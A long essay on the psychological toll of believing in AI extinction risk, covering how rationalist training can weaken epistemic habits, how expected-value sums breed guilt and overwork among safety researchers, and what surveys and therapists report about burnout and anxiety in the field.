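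Harry Frankfurt, another philosopher who replied in the book, thinks Scheffler underrates how much people value for its own sake. An artist might find it enormously satisfying to make a marvellous painting even if everyone who could admire it would soon be dead. In *Bootstrapping the Afterlife*, Altshuler defends Scheffler by distinguishing valuing a thing from valuing the work of making it. He imagines Frankfurt alone on an island with a quill and a scroll, knowing that the sea will swallow the island soon after his death. Frankfurt might still find the philosophy interesting, but Altshuler doubts he would bother to write it down. Altshuler concedes that Frankfurt could answer that the island has no living readers either, so his not writing there would show little about whether he needs future ones.

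Altshuler has a different objection to the contrast with ordinary death. People choose their projects knowing roughly how long they will live, so knowing they will die doesn't ruin those projects. The fair comparison would be with someone who learns they will die very soon, news that often wrecks plans. Some of the shock in Scheffler's story may then come from the change of timetable, which people can adapt to.

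In *Doomsday Needn't Be So Bad*, Timmerman separates how people would react from how they ought to. He imagines a sculptor, Alice, carving an ice sculpture for a one-night exhibition. It will melt by dawn, and nobody will photograph it. Halfway through, she learns that humanity has become infertile. The same guests will see the sculpture and enjoy it just as much, so he thinks she would be misguided to value it less. He adds that most people's jobs, hobbies and goals are mainly for people who are already alive.

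His argument applies well to the beach, because the friends, the guitar and the waves are no worse this afternoon for anything that may happen in twenty years. It applies even more clearly to cocoa. Scheffler himself says that comfort and pleasure seem the least likely things to suffer, although James's novel makes him wonder whether they would. So losing the expectation that humanity will continue may explain why a person gives up on a book or a long research project, but it is a poor explanation for guilt about a hot drink, which Mowshowitz's new cause explains better.

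The people Salamon met may be as close as anyone has come to living through Scheffler's thought experiment. Their experience partly supports his prediction that people would lose heart and enjoy even small pleasures less. Pace got better without deciding the danger was over, which is roughly what Wolf would expect.

People may need humanity to survive, or they may only need to believe that it will. Boston Review's *Death and the Afterlife* describes a thought experiment that Scheffler uses to separate the two. Suppose people's activities have stopped mattering to them because humanity is about to end. A powerful being offers either to restore humanity's future or to give them a drug that makes them falsely believe in it. Scheffler expects people to consider the drug much worse, because their activities would only seem to matter. Many people have told Salamon that they choose not to think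 much about Singularity scenarios in case it destabilises them, and she suspects that some of them could do useful technical work. Avoiding the subject is milder than taking the drug, since they may have better things to do, but anyone who would refuse the drug should feel a bit uncomfortable about avoiding it.

### Weakening the habits that keep out bad ideas

People can think carefully about their values and still reach strange conclusions if they have lost the habits that normally prevent this. Salamon thinks this happened to some newcomers, and she attributes it to both the Sequences, a long series of essays on reasoning by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, and CFAR's classes. Several of the habits that protect people from believing nonsense also make it harder to think about AI.

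The Sequences make some effort to break readers' habit of dismissing whatever sounds absurd. This habit can lead people to reject important truths. In 2008, for example, most people would have found it ridiculous to predict that machines would be writing essays and computer code by 2023. But the same habit leads people to reject claims to have built a perpetual-motion machine or to be the messiah, and someone who gives it up has to find the flaw in each claim.

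The Sequences also discourage people from saying "I don't know" whenever they lack official evidence. No such evidence exists for an event that has never happened, so a person who waits for it will never form a view about extinction by AI. But people who drop the habit may become confident after reading a few blog posts. Eli Tyre, who commented on Salamon's essay, thinks people who have no data on a question should first say "I don't know" and then offer a guess, clearly marked as a guess.

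The Sequences also discourage compartmentalisation, the habit of keeping a belief in one part of life from affecting the rest. It allows someone to agree that AI will transform the world within ten years and then plan a career as though nothing will change, as many of the people Carlsmith met seemed to do. But it also limits the damage when a belief is wrong. A chemist with a mad theory about the pyramids can still do sound chemistry if the theory doesn't affect their lab work.

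Participants often arrived at CFAR's workshops with fixed tastes about which people, organisations and ideas were "yucky". The workshops taught them to question such a reaction and find out what caused it, and they sometimes then overrode it. This helps someone who has rejected a good idea because unfashionable people hold it, but it may hurt someone who feels uneasy around a charming group leader and can't yet say why.

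Most people also pursue several goals at once and don't let any of them take over. People would tell CFAR that they knew some hobby wasn't rational but they liked it anyway. CFAR's staff explicitly warned against the idea that rational people must be cold and joyless, but they also encouraged people to make their goals more consistent with each other. Some participants then decided that nearly everything they wanted was really a means to one supreme goal. That could be useful to someone who has been ignoring something urgent, but if the supreme goal turns out to be mistaken, they have no other goals to fall back on.

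CFAR's Goal-Factoring class used to teach people to name the outcome they were studying for, rather than say "I'm studying for my exam because I'm a college student". Salamon gives the example of a student who might save four months by finishing a PhD early, and who should therefore be willing to spend several hours working out how to get the adviser to agree. People who only do what their role requires rarely think of this. But a role also keeps someone going when the outcome looks doubtful. A teacher who prepares lessons because that is what teachers do will still prepare them in the week she becomes convinced that the world is ending. If she has trained herself to prepare them only for the sake of her pupils' careers in 2050, she has lost one of the other reasons that would have kept her valuing the work.

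It can make sense to be closed-minded, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose somebody hears a hundred absurd-sounding claims in their life, two of which are true. If they dismiss them all, they make two mistakes. If they instead judge each claim on its merits, and judge correctly nine times out of ten, they will on average accept 1.8 of the true claims (0.9 × 2) and 9.8 of the false ones (0.1 × 98). More than four-fifths of the strange claims they accept will be false, although they reason quite well. Judging each claim might still be worthwhile if one of the true ones is about human extinction, but the false beliefs will harm other areas of their life.

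Jiro, another commenter, made the related objection that people have these habits because they reason badly, and that Salamon was proposing to switch off the error-checking. Jiro compared disabling it only where it blocks accurate beliefs to letting the police search a house without a warrant as long as the owner is guilty. Everyone thinks their own beliefs are accurate, so in practice the exception would always apply. This is a good objection to any general rule for dropping defences, but a person can sometimes examine one of their habits and find it too strict, as people who got over a childhood fear of foreigners have done.

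Hadshar lacked a common defence when she argued with her partner. She writes that it never occurred to her to say that she was unhappy with the conclusion, though she didn't know why, so she wouldn't change her mind yet. Most people use this defence automatically when a salesman has an answer for everything. It is crude because it works equally well against good arguments, but it gives people time to think.

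A different commenter described bright, open-minded friends who were furious when he suggested unorthodox changes to their degrees. He wondered whether some part of them had correctly foreseen that reasoning this way would upend their lives. One fear he imagined was that people who took up these methods might no longer be able to ask their mothers for advice when they were lost. Pace did lose something like this for a time, but he now finds it interesting to argue with his mother and thinks he can learn from her even when he can't accept what she says as it stands.

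### How people learn not to notice

Salamon thinks CFAR's work weakened people's defences without anyone there intending it, because it included some reality-masking puzzles, which teach people to hide part of the world from themselves. She uses "puzzle" to mean any situation that gets a person to tinker by trying something, seeing the result and adjusting.

Her tutoring job shows how this happens without any intention to deceive. She explains something and the student looks blank, which is unpleasant for both of them. Next time she rephrases it slightly or nods encouragingly, and the student nods back. That feels better, so she does it again, and the student learns that nodding pleases her. After some months both are very good at producing the signs of understanding, and she can no longer tell whether the student understands. The feedback rewarded her for making the signs of confusion disappear,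 which she could do by teaching well or by cueing the student to hide them.

People usually rationalise, or talk themselves into something, on their own. Here the tutor and the student were fooling her together, and neither could have done it alone. Salamon wanted a concept that covered this because she thinks groups do it too.

Pace objected that the problem might be how people approach a puzzle. He had also tutored maths because his mother made him, but nobody paid him, so he had little reason to chase results. He drew diagrams, had fun and noticed no such effect. Salamon liked the example and clarified that whether something is a puzzle depends on the person. Pace's example also suggests that caring less about getting a particular result could help.

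CFAR's staff hoped that people would think seriously about AI, and they could see when someone stopped changing the subject. This put an instructor in a position rather like the tutor's. The instructor could succeed either by answering a person's doubts or by finding an exercise that stopped the doubts without answering them, and the two can look the same to the instructor. Salamon guesses that the amount of reality-masking was "strategically significant" but not overwhelming.

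The commenter interstice suggested that the wish for a meaningful life is a puzzle of this sort. If ordinary AI researchers will solve the safety problem on their own, outsiders who have given their careers to it matter less, which gives them a motive to think those researchers are incompetent. People inside the established institutions have the opposite motive. The commenter thought this helped explain why opinion in 2020 split roughly along those lines. It explains less now that researchers at the leading AI companies are publicly warning of extinction, although they too might enjoy feeling that everything depends on them.

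Salamon couldn't classify one case, in which a person's strong gut reaction against weird arguments shuts down their explicit reasoning whenever it leads somewhere strange. If a teacher helps them quieten the reaction, they can reach conclusions they couldn't reach before, but they also stop noticing whatever the reaction had been responding to. The teacher may have no way to tell in advance whether the gain or the loss matters more.

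## How a sense of personal leverage turns into guilt and overwork

Two sisters both think there is a 10% chance that AI will cause human extinction. One drives a bus and the other does alignment research. Both may lie awake worrying, but only the researcher wonders whether she should get up and work. She believes she has personal leverage, meaning that her own choices could noticeably change the outcome. The bus driver can take Sunday off without affecting the risk, but the researcher thinks her own day off makes the catastrophe very slightly more likely, so resting feels like harming other people.

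Zvi Mowshowitz draws a similar line in *AI: Practical Advice for the Worried*. Employees of the RAND Corporation, who planned American nuclear strategy, didn't pay into their retirement accounts because they didn't expect to live long enough to need the money. Mowshowitz thinks this was perhaps not so crazy, given the close calls of the Cold War. In his view, though, a small, real risk of annihilation shouldn't radically change what people do unless their actions affect that risk. People whose actions do affect it can "shut up and multiply", meaning work out the expected value of each option and act on the answer. Every alignment researcher hopes to be one of these people, and for them the answer is alarming.

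Leverage often feels exciting at first. Luisa Rodriguez, an interviewer for 80,000 Hours, which advises people on doing good through their careers, told the self-help writer Spencer Greenberg that she had a "high" when she first came to believe in existential risk. She felt she had learned something important that few people took seriously, and she found the ideas as interesting as a good science-fiction novel. She finds this a bit awkward to admit, but therapists who treat people in the field told her it was common. Greenberg said that knowing something that bears on the fate of the world is very attractive and can give people a purpose and a community. He added that people in many other fields are also drawn to special knowledge, so the excitement is no evidence that the knowledge is correct.

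Having something to do can also make the fear easier to bear. Greenberg's team surveyed people working on existential risk, animal welfare and similar causes, and some reported that their anxiety fell once they started working on the problem. A couple complained that a question about the toll on their mental health had no option for saying the work had improved it. The researcher may therefore find her fear easier to bear than her sister does.

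### The sum that makes rest look monstrous

Suppose that 1,000 researchers, working for five years, lower the chance of human extinction by one percentage point. These figures are invented, but someone who puts the risk at 10% could easily find them reasonable. The benefit in expected lives, meaning the average over all the ways things might turn out, is:

0.01 × 8,000,000,000 = 80,000,000 lives

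80,000,000 ÷ 1,000 researchers = 80,000 lives each

80,000 ÷ (5 years × 2,000 hours) = 8 lives per working hour

At this rate, a researcher who spends four hours at the cinema with a friend has let 32 people die. A two-week holiday means 640 deaths, and ten minutes in a queue for hot cocoa means more than one. Most people would think it monstrous to walk past 32 drowning strangers to see a film. Counting the future generations that extinction would prevent makes the number far larger.

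Working more doesn't relieve the guilt, because the calculation is the same for every extra hour. If the researcher works until midnight, the next hour still counts as eight lives. One person in Greenberg's survey wrote that "no amount of work registers as enough" when the need is effectively unlimited. *Guilt that doesn’t track performance*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes the same experience. Ordinary guilt eases with effort, so someone who has neglected a friend can call them and feel better. The researcher's guilt moves on to something else, because it comes from the gap between what one person can do and what needs doing.

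### Where the sum goes wrong

Eight lives an hour is an average over all researchers' hours. To decide whether to go to the cinema, the researcher needs to know what one more hour would add, which is probably much less, since people tend to do the most promising work first. If quadrupling the work only doubles the reduction in risk, an extra hour is worth half the average, or four lives.

That figure is for an hour of good work, and by eleven at night she may be working half as well, which reduces it to two lives. If she then sleeps badly and loses half an hour of good work the next morning, she loses those two lives again, so by her own arithmetic she would have done just as much good by seeing the film.

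Other people may be doing the same work. Suppose there is an even chance that another group would have run her experiment soon enough that her running it made no difference. Without counting the lost morning, her late hour is now worth one life.

She also can't be certain that her work helps. *A simple argument for trying less hard* (Schmied, 2026) lists ways people trying to make AI safer could make things worse. Badly designed regulation might increase the risk of war between great powers, activists might turn half the public against the cause, and safety research might speed up AI progress. Concern about AI safety contributed to the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models now cause much of the worry. Schmied is sceptical of several of these risks but thinks nobody can neglect them. He quotes Holden Karnofsky, who works on AI safety and thinks the odds that such work does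 good rather than harm are "worse than 51/49".

If the odds are 51/49 and the possible harm is as large as the possible good, her work is worth 2% of what it would be if it were certain to help (0.51 − 0.49). The late hour is then worth 0.02 lives, or one life for every fifty hours.

These discounts are as invented as the original figures, and someone else could reasonably choose milder ones, but a few plausible adjustments have made the answer 400 times smaller. In the original calculation, each hour of work lowers the chance of extinction by one part in a billion. Nothing in a researcher's experience would help her tell that from one part in a trillion, which would make her hour worth 0.008 lives before any discounts. She therefore shouldn't feel sure that she has killed 32 people.

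### What the stakes still justify

Saving one life per fifty hours of overtime is still a lot of good. *Impact obsession* (2023), an essay by a therapist named Ewelina and her co-author David, uses the figure of two children's lives saved per $10,000 donated. At that rate, the researcher's late hour does as much good as giving away $100. Few jobs do that much good per hour, which is a strong reason to work hard. But most people wouldn't think her monstrous for keeping $100, so she needn't feel that way about going to the cinema instead of working.

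Someone who counts trillions of future people can make the number enormous again. The number of people at stake doesn't affect which way of working is best, though, because it multiplies the value of every hour equally. Suppose the researcher can work 2,000 hours a year for ten years, or 3,000 hours a year for four years before she burns out and leaves the field:

10 × 2,000 = 20,000 hours

4 × 3,000 = 12,000 hours

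At the original eight lives an hour, the steady career saves 160,000 lives and the four-year sprint saves 96,000. The gap would be wider if each hour saved more lives. If she believes the calculation that made her ashamed of taking an evening off, she should be 2,000 times as ashamed of the sprint.

This comparison assumes her work will still matter in ten years. If AI systems that could end humanity arrive in four years, she gets 12,000 hours from the sprint and only 8,000 from the steady pace. The totals are equal at six years, or at five if the sprint's extra thousand hours a year are only half as productive. So a person who expects the crisis within three years has a real argument for long hours, if they can keep them up that long.

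In *What should you change in response to an “emergency”?*, Salamon makes the same point about time. Skipping sleep may help someone who has five hours to fix a problem, but someone who has a year will probably do better to sleep as usual. She adds that it matters how well people know what to do. If a family will lose their home unless they pay the mortgage, it may make sense to work long hours at a mind-numbing job, because they know the money will solve the problem. Salamon thought nobody had a comparably accurate picture of how to make AI safe, and she wouldn't have been surprised if the most dangerous period were two years away or more than thirty. She suspected that most people exhausting themselves on a particular plan might do at least as much good, even within five years, by building up their general abilities.

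Her argument was stronger for an open-ended search for ideas than for a definite task. A researcher who has to finish a safety test before a company releases its next model is more like the family with the mortgage, and two weeks of late nights might be well worth it, though years of them would be a mistake. A commenter on *Hiking*, another essay about sustainable work, compares doing good to an endurance hunt, where walking is sometimes fine and running flat out is sometimes suddenly very valuable.

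An organiser at PauseAI US sees people make this mistake with short forecasts. According to *Freaking out about x-risk doesn't help*, some activists seem to tell themselves that they only have to keep going for three years, after which they will have either won or died. They get frustrated that protests grow slowly and hope for a viral video instead. One reader asked whether the organiser's view meant giving up on the possibility that the crisis really is close. The organiser asked in reply whether these people were working on that possibility or "just panicking". That is a fair question, but it doesn't address the case of people who are calmly doing useful work at high speed because they expect little time.

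### Heroic responsibility

The sum doesn't imply that preventing extinction is any particular person's job. Many people in Salamon's circle took the idea that it was their own job partly from Eliezer Yudkowsky's fan fiction *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*. In a passage reproduced in LessWrong's entry on *Heroic responsibility*, Harry tells Hermione that "whatever happens, no matter what, it's always your fault." He says she is still responsible if she reports a problem to a teacher who does nothing, and that following the school rules or trying her best is no excuse.

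This attitude can be useful in practical matters. A later post, also called *Heroic Responsibility*, gives the example of a car dealer whose advertising agency keeps failing to send out his ads because its departments pass the problem back and forth. The agency may be at fault, but the dealer is losing sales, so he calls people there until somebody fixes it. One commenter mentions E. D. Morel, a shipping clerk in the 1890s who noticed that his company was sending guns and manacles to the Congo and bringing back rubber. It wasn't his job to find out why, but he did, and he set out to stop the abuses.

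Another commenter asked how anyone can live this way if every problem that nobody else will solve is theirs to solve, and there are countless such problems. Others replied that people choose which problems to take on, and that the dealer is responsible for his business but not for the whole world. That limit is sensible for a car dealer, but it gives little relief to a researcher whose chosen problem is the survival of humanity, because nearly everything then becomes her responsibility, including her own sleep and her colleagues' mistakes.

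The talk *Taking ethics seriously and enjoying the process* recommends heroic responsibility to effective altruists. One commenter objected that if 100 people each solve 1% of a problem, they solve all of it, but if they each try to solve all of it and manage only 0.01%, 99% is left. The commenter thinks people who feel responsible for everything take on more than they can handle, cut corners that turn out to matter, and leave useful jobs because they can't see how those jobs would solve the whole problem. The speaker answered that people who feel too little responsibility do far more damage, which is harder to notice because it consists of things nobody did. Both could be right, since the speaker was thinking mostly of the general public and the commenter was advising people who already feel responsible for a great deal.

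Heroic responsibility can also do harm outside AI. In a comment on Salamon's essay, Kaj Sotala called the idea "particularly toxic". When suicidal friends clung to him for help, he had the same thoughts that Singularity scenarios had given him. He wondered what right he had to rest while someone else was so much worse off, and reasoned that if he couldn't save his friends, their deaths would be his fault.

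### Can a morality ask too much?

Philosophers have long argued about whether a moral theory can be wrong because it is too hard to live by. *Altruistic perfectionism, burnout, and moral demandingness* uses "moral demandingness" to mean that a theory requires sacrifices that seem burdensome or excessive. Critics most often raise this objection against utilitarianism, which requires people to do whatever produces the most wellbeing overall. A critic might be more certain that an occasional evening at the cinema is permissible than of any theory that forbids it.

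Defenders can reply that morality is demanding because the world contains a lot of suffering, and that comfortable people would prefer a theory that lets them stay comfortable. Susan Wolf's essay "Moral Saints", which Schmied recommends, makes a different objection that holds even if the theory's calculations are right. Wolf argues that someone who was as morally good as possible at every moment would have no room for many of the interests and talents that make a life worth having, so people shouldn't aspire to be like that.

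Greenberg told 80,000 Hours that even if a very demanding moral theory is true, people who wholeheartedly believe it may burn out and so do less of what it requires. They may also deceive themselves. Someone who thinks only doing good can justify an action has to claim that they see their friends because it makes them more productive, when really they just like their friends.

But if the researcher rests only to work better, she will still feel guilty about any rest beyond the minimum, and she'll have to keep checking whether she has reached it. *Impact obsession* describes this problem and notes that a hobby can feel empty to someone who took it up only to recover for work. The researcher needs to think, as Wolf does, that parts of her life can be worthwhile for their own sake.

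### Wanting to be the one who helps

Rodriguez eventually admitted to herself that some of her guilt came from feeling special. She thought she might be one of a few people who could make a difference to whether humanity solves these problems, and she called this "a bit of a saviour complex". Saying it aloud felt "yucky" because it seemed close to narcissism. She also noticed that part of her wanted people to admire her for working hard and her manager to think of her as a good student. She now thinks that she is playing her part, that it isn't enormous, and that a few extra hours this week won't save the world.

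*Impact obsession* offers an exercise for separating the wish for a good outcome from the wish to have brought it about. It compares a world with a million committed altruists to one with only a hundred. The first is probably much better, although each altruist matters less in it. Someone who cared only about the outcome would be delighted to find that their help wasn't needed, and would welcome a rejection from a safety organisation as a sign that it had stronger applicants. Feeling hurt by the rejection shows that a person also wants to matter personally, a wish the essay describes as perfectly human.

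People can overstate how much depends on them even when their facts are right. Suppose a project will save 80,000 expected lives, but only if both a researcher and the engineer who runs her computers take part. Each can truthfully say that all 80,000 lives would be lost without them, but adding their claims together gives 160,000 lives saved. One commenter on *Heroic Responsibility* recommends the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing credit among people who produce something together. Here it gives each of them 40,000 lives. The researcher should still consider all 80,000 when deciding whether to resign, because they would all be lost if she left. But if she blames herself for all 80,000 whenever something goes wrong, she is taking the engineer's share of the blame as well as her own.

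Rodriguez wasn't sure what to do about her sense of being special. 80,000 Hours tells people to be ambitious because ambitious careers are more likely to make a big difference, and she thought this message contributed to the guilt. Greenberg agreed that feeling special and feeling guilty are connected, since people feel responsible only for things they think they can affect. Someone convinced that they couldn't help would feel no responsibility, but they would also lose the sense of purpose that Rodriguez enjoyed at the beginning. So he would leave her sense of being special as it is and ask whether she had done anything wrong. If she doesn't think that everyone who could make a difference is morally required to work 80 hours a week, she has broken no rule that she would apply to anyone else.

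### Boom and bust

The therapists Rodriguez consulted told her that as people spend longer in the field, they often fall into a different pattern, in which they give the work everything they have, neglect their own needs, and eventually crash. The cycle may then start again. One person in the survey described alternating between working frantically and being so burnt out that they procrastinated.

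*Impact obsession* explains how guilt can keep the cycle going. When people worry that they aren't doing enough, they sleep badly and struggle to rest, so they get less done and have more to feel guilty about. They often mistake exhaustion for laziness and push harder. They may also lose motivation halfway through a project because they can't be sure that it is the best one they could be doing. Some distrust work they enjoy because they think their excitement must be biasing them, and choose something dull instead. Ewelina and David did much of this themselves. They ignored the early symptoms because they thought that burnout only happened to people who were weak-minded or not dedicated enough.

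Rose Hadshar had no such illusion when she set out to take her work more seriously, but knowing the danger didn't protect her. This may be because a general warning about overwork doesn't tell people when to stop. To know that, they have to notice that they are tired or have begun to dread the work, and treat this as a reason to do less. Someone who thinks that each hour of rest means eight more deaths will find this very hard, because tiredness looks like an excuse. Hadshar did stop, and in her comment on Salamon's essay she thinks it was good that she gave up early. She guesses that she would have done herself substantially more damage if she had pushed a bit harder. By the time she wrote the comment, she was starting to be able to care again.

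## How common the distress is, and what else could explain it

Pace, Hadshar and Sotala chose to write about their experiences. People who accept the same arguments without becoming distressed have little reason to post about it, so we can learn from personal accounts what the distress is like, but very little about how common it is.

Spencer Greenberg's team came closest to measuring how common the distress is. They surveyed people who work on existential risk, animal welfare and similar causes, or on building the effective altruism community. Greenberg discussed the results with Luisa Rodriguez on 80,000 Hours in 2026. Between 60 and 110 people answered each question, since some questions were optional and some people didn't finish the survey. Most were aged 25 to 45 and had worked in their field for less than ten years.

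### What the survey found

The team gave people a list of psychological problems and asked which ones they had experienced in their work. The median person picked six. Trouble switching off after work was the most common (68%), followed by imposter syndrome (60%), burnout (59%), guilt (56%) and anxiety or worry (54%). Fewer people reported loneliness (32%), hopelessness or depression (29%), relationship difficulties (28%) or fear of their own or other people's death (22%). About half (52%) said their problems did at least moderate harm to their productivity, and 45% had considered cutting back or leaving.

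Very few had what Greenberg would call a clinical disorder, such as major depression or generalised anxiety. Rodriguez was surprised that so many people had thought about leaving without being ill. Greenberg answered that these diagnoses describe particular patterns, and people can struggle a great deal without fitting either.

The figures are rough. If 80 people answered a question, a result of 54% could easily reflect a true figure anywhere from 43% to 65%, even with random sampling, so guilt's two-point lead over anxiety is too small to mean much. The sample wasn't random, either. People who are struggling may be more likely to answer a survey about it, which would push the figures up, while people who had already burned out and left the field probably never saw it, which would push them down.

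The survey also had no comparison group, such as nurses or tax lawyers, so we can't tell whether a 59% burnout rate is high. Greenberg gave no separate figures for people who work on AI, whose rate of distress could be higher than the overall rate. For example, if half the respondents worked on problems that don't threaten humanity and none of them picked fear of death, then 44% of the others must have picked it to make the overall figure 22%.

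Still, the problems most obviously connected with extinction are near the bottom of the list. Three times as many people had trouble switching off as feared death, and only about 9% mentioned death when asked to describe their difficulties in their own words. Junior doctors might report the same top five problems. But people who think every hour of their work could save lives would also be likely to feel guilty and have trouble switching off, so the ranking fits more than one explanation.

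The respondents whose anxiety fell once they started working on the problem must have been distressed before they took the job. *sam s shortform* describes a similar case. Over about a year from March 2023, sam s became increasingly anxious that AI would cause extinction. That fear has since gone, and sam s now worries about things like talking to people and preparing presentations. Taking action has helped, but it still makes sam s anxious, and not taking action makes sam s depressed.

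A survey of this size gives little information about rare and severe breakdowns. If one person in 200 had one, a sample of 100 people would include none of them about 60% of the time (0.995^100 ≈ 0.61). The real chance of missing them is higher, since people who have had a serious breakdown may be too ill to answer or may have left.

### What therapists and employers see

Rodriguez consulted therapists who mostly treat people working on existential risk. They told her that after the early excitement, some clients enter a sort of permanent low-grade emergency, compulsively checking the news and X and feeling unable to slow down. Others later come to think the problem is so hard that nothing they do will matter.

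Some clients can no longer relate to close friends over questions such as whether it is acceptable to do safety work at a company like OpenAI. Friends can usually disagree about each other's employers, but this is much harder when one thinks the other's job may be helping to end the world. Clients also struggle over whether to have children and whether to save for retirement.

A psychotherapist with clients in AI safety published a similar list in 2023, with a short sketch of each problem. In one, an engineer at a company that fights ageing decides that AI will either kill everyone or cure ageing by itself. He quits, then wonders whether there is any point in flossing his teeth. In another, a woman sees a therapist who treats her fear as irrational, and feels that even her therapist doesn't understand her. In a third, a woman finds the arguments for the risk convincing but sees that many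 eminent scientists don't, and wonders whether she is overreacting.

The psychotherapist said that none of these problems was unique to AI safety, but that they were far more common among clients in that field than among others. Greenberg's survey has no such comparison, but this one rests on a single therapist's clients, and people with these problems would look for a therapist who writes about them. One reader who had nothing to do with AI safety replied that they had all the same problems.

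Therapists only meet people who ask for help, so they can describe the distress in detail but don't know how widespread it is. Employers see a wider group because they know who is off sick. In September 2026 the Financial Times reported that several employees of the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests new AI models, had taken sick leave because of stress. According to Kommersant's *Сотрудники ИИ-компаний жалуются на стресс из-за психологического давления*, a Russian summary of that report, the institute's staff had a tight schedule for testing unreleased models and feared how quickly the models were improving and spreading. Many researchers elsewhere had resigned, citing moral fatigue, psychological strain and doubts about the safety of their work.

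Sick leave is stronger evidence than a ticked box on a form, because taking it has consequences for the employee and somebody usually has to approve it. But "several" could mean three people or thirty, and staff in other government offices also take leave for stress. The report also blames both the schedule and the fear, and a punishing schedule might make people ill whatever they were testing.

Jacob Coxon, the researcher who resigned from Anthropic that month, told the BBC that his former colleagues were frightened too. The News International's *AI staff are 'genuinely frightened,' ex-Anthropic researcher says* (2026) reports that he saw "a strong chance" of AI ending humanity in the near term unless companies slowed down soon. He knows these people, but he left because he was alarmed, and he may have talked most with colleagues who felt the same. Being frightened is also different from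 being unwell. An engineer can say she thinks her company is taking terrible risks and still sleep and work well.

### Asking the public

The most alarming figures come from *Existential anxiety about artificial intelligence (AI)* (Alkhalifah, Bedaiwi and colleagues, 2024), which surveyed 300 members of the public in Saudi Arabia through social media in the second half of 2023. It reported that 96% had AI-related anxiety about death, 93% about condemnation, 92.7% about life being meaningless and 87.7% about guilt. If these figures were right, nearly everyone would be more distressed than the people who work on AI risk.

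The questionnaire was written years before ChatGPT to measure existential anxiety in general. Its thirteen yes-or-no statements include "I often think about death, and this causes me anxiety." The team kept the wording and put "In terms of recent Artificial intelligence development" before each statement. A person who often lies awake thinking about death would probably say yes with or without that phrase. The team didn't give half the participants the original version for comparison, so we can't tell from the results how much AI added to people's anxiety.

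The participants' other answers show that the phrase had little effect on how they responded. Of the 300, 143 said they didn't know of recent AI such as ChatGPT, but 271 agreed with the statement about death. These add up to 414, so at least 114 people must have said both that recent developments in AI often made them anxious about death and that they didn't know of any.

The headline percentages are also higher than the answers to any single question. Each worry had two or three statements, and the figures fit only if the team counted everyone who gave an anxious answer to at least one of them. That is how 90% agreeing with the statement about death became 96% with a fear of death. And 82% answered no to "I know life has meaning", which would be an astonishing result anywhere. The questions were in English, so some people may have misread them, or the team may have recorded the answers to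 that one the wrong way round. (The paper's text and its tables also disagree about how many participants had jobs.)

The team did ask one question about AI, and 45% agreed at least partially that they had a genuine fear it might soon replace them at work. That is a large share, but it is half the rate the study reports for dread of death, and the fear is about losing a job.

A doctor's account may be a better guide to ordinary worry. In *‘I think I have AI anxiety’*, Blashki (2026) describes a patient who told him, half smiling, "I think I've got anxiety about AI." The patient wasn't having panic attacks or describing clinical anxiety, and Blashki took the feeling to be a persistent unease that many people share. Among people who work on these problems, Greenberg likewise found that most were strained but few were ill.

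### People who were already anxious

Greenberg says he has always tended to look for things that could go wrong. When he was younger, he worried so much at weekends that he couldn't enjoy them. People like that may be more likely than others to come across an argument that everyone could die, and to keep thinking about it. If so, the field would contain many anxious people even if the work harmed nobody.

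The effect could be large. Suppose 200 in every 1,000 people are worriers, and 3% of worriers but only 1% of everyone else end up working on catastrophic risks. The field would then have 6 worriers and 8 others, so 43% of the people in it would be worriers, compared with 20% of the population. These numbers are invented, but a survey of the field would find the same high rate of anxiety whether or not the work had caused it.

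Michael Smith, a CFAR co-founder who writes as Valentine, made a much stronger claim in 2022, when he compared fear of AI to an addiction. In his account, an alcoholic drinks to escape an unbearable feeling, but drinking doesn't address its cause, so they drink again whenever the feeling returns. He thought many people on LessWrong were using thoughts of the end of the world in the same way. He advised them to get sober, meaning to face whatever the fear was covering up.

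In *Consider chilling out in 2028* (2025), he guesses what that might be. Some very clever people may have been hurt as babies, before they had words or even a sense that other people existed, and the pain may have affected how they see the whole world. When they meet, they tell each other how doomed everyone is. This feels a little like being heard, but nobody comforts them, so they describe the doom in still darker terms. His parents had lived through warnings that the air would be unbreathable by the 1970s, that the population would collapse and that the world would end in 2012 with the Mayan calendar. His father's theory was that people who can't face their own deaths project the fear onto the world.

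Valentine's best evidence is a story about himself. Around 2015, he was explaining to a facilitator at a retreat that humanity was ignoring its real problems. The facilitator said he didn't understand all of it, but that Valentine seemed upset, and asked if he could hug him. Valentine started to cry.

Readers of the 2022 post disagreed about whether it described them. One said it matched how they used to live and that the advice would have helped them a lot. Others said their experience was nothing like it, even though they expected AI to wipe out humanity. One had been terrified of death from age five to about ten, long before they had heard of AI. Another knew two people in a similar spiral about the environment. He thought they had ordinary anxiety, and that the fate of the planet gave them a more respectable reason for it than their own fairly comfortable lives did.

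Valentine admits that his theory may be wrong and would be hard to test, and he thinks the danger from AI is real. He compares the distress to a panic attack in a burning building, which makes it harder to escape and isn't cured by proof that the building is on fire. By the same logic, showing that someone is panicking about AI doesn't make the danger any smaller. Critics of his post also found it hard to believe that a wide range of accomplished researchers had all suffered a childhood injury that distorted their judgement about AI and nothing else.

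He proposed that if the world in January 2028 still felt much as it had in mid-2025, with disaster always seeming imminent, people should seriously reconsider their focus on doom. The first person to reply objected that most people who expected dangerous AI fairly soon had something like 2032 to 2037 in mind, so an uneventful 2027 would give them little reason to reconsider. The proposed condition already looks unlikely to be met, since AI has changed a great deal since mid-2025. It was also a poor test of the proposal's theory about trauma, because AI could become very dangerous even if some of the people who fear it are also reliving something from early childhood.

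The milder claim, that some people apply an existing habit of mind to AI, has more support. Sotala had the same thoughts about his suicidal friends as about Singularity scenarios, and Hadshar's first bad episode was over malaria. Rodriguez says much of her motivation is fear of disappointing people and being judged. Greenberg suspects many people learn early that telling themselves they aren't doing enough gets results, and are then afraid to stop. Someone who got through school that way would probably feel guilty in any demanding job, and might feel much worse in one where eight billion lives seemed to be at stake.

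But if most people in the field had long-standing anxiety, Greenberg's team would probably have found more than a few clinical disorders.

### Insecure jobs

A second possibility is that the distress comes from working conditions. After Greenberg published his results, a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum compared them with figures for early-career academics, who are also clever, ambitious young people working long hours for uncertain rewards. The commenter used a chatbot to collect the academic figures, which come mainly from two surveys by the journal Nature, one of 6,320 PhD students and one of 7,600 postdocs, and from a meta-analysis of nine studies of PhD students.

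| | Greenberg's survey | Early-career academics |
|---|---|---|
| Work and rest | 68% had trouble switching off | 78% of PhD students put work–life balance among their top five concerns |
| Imposter feelings | 60% | 42% of PhD students in an Australian study had them frequently |
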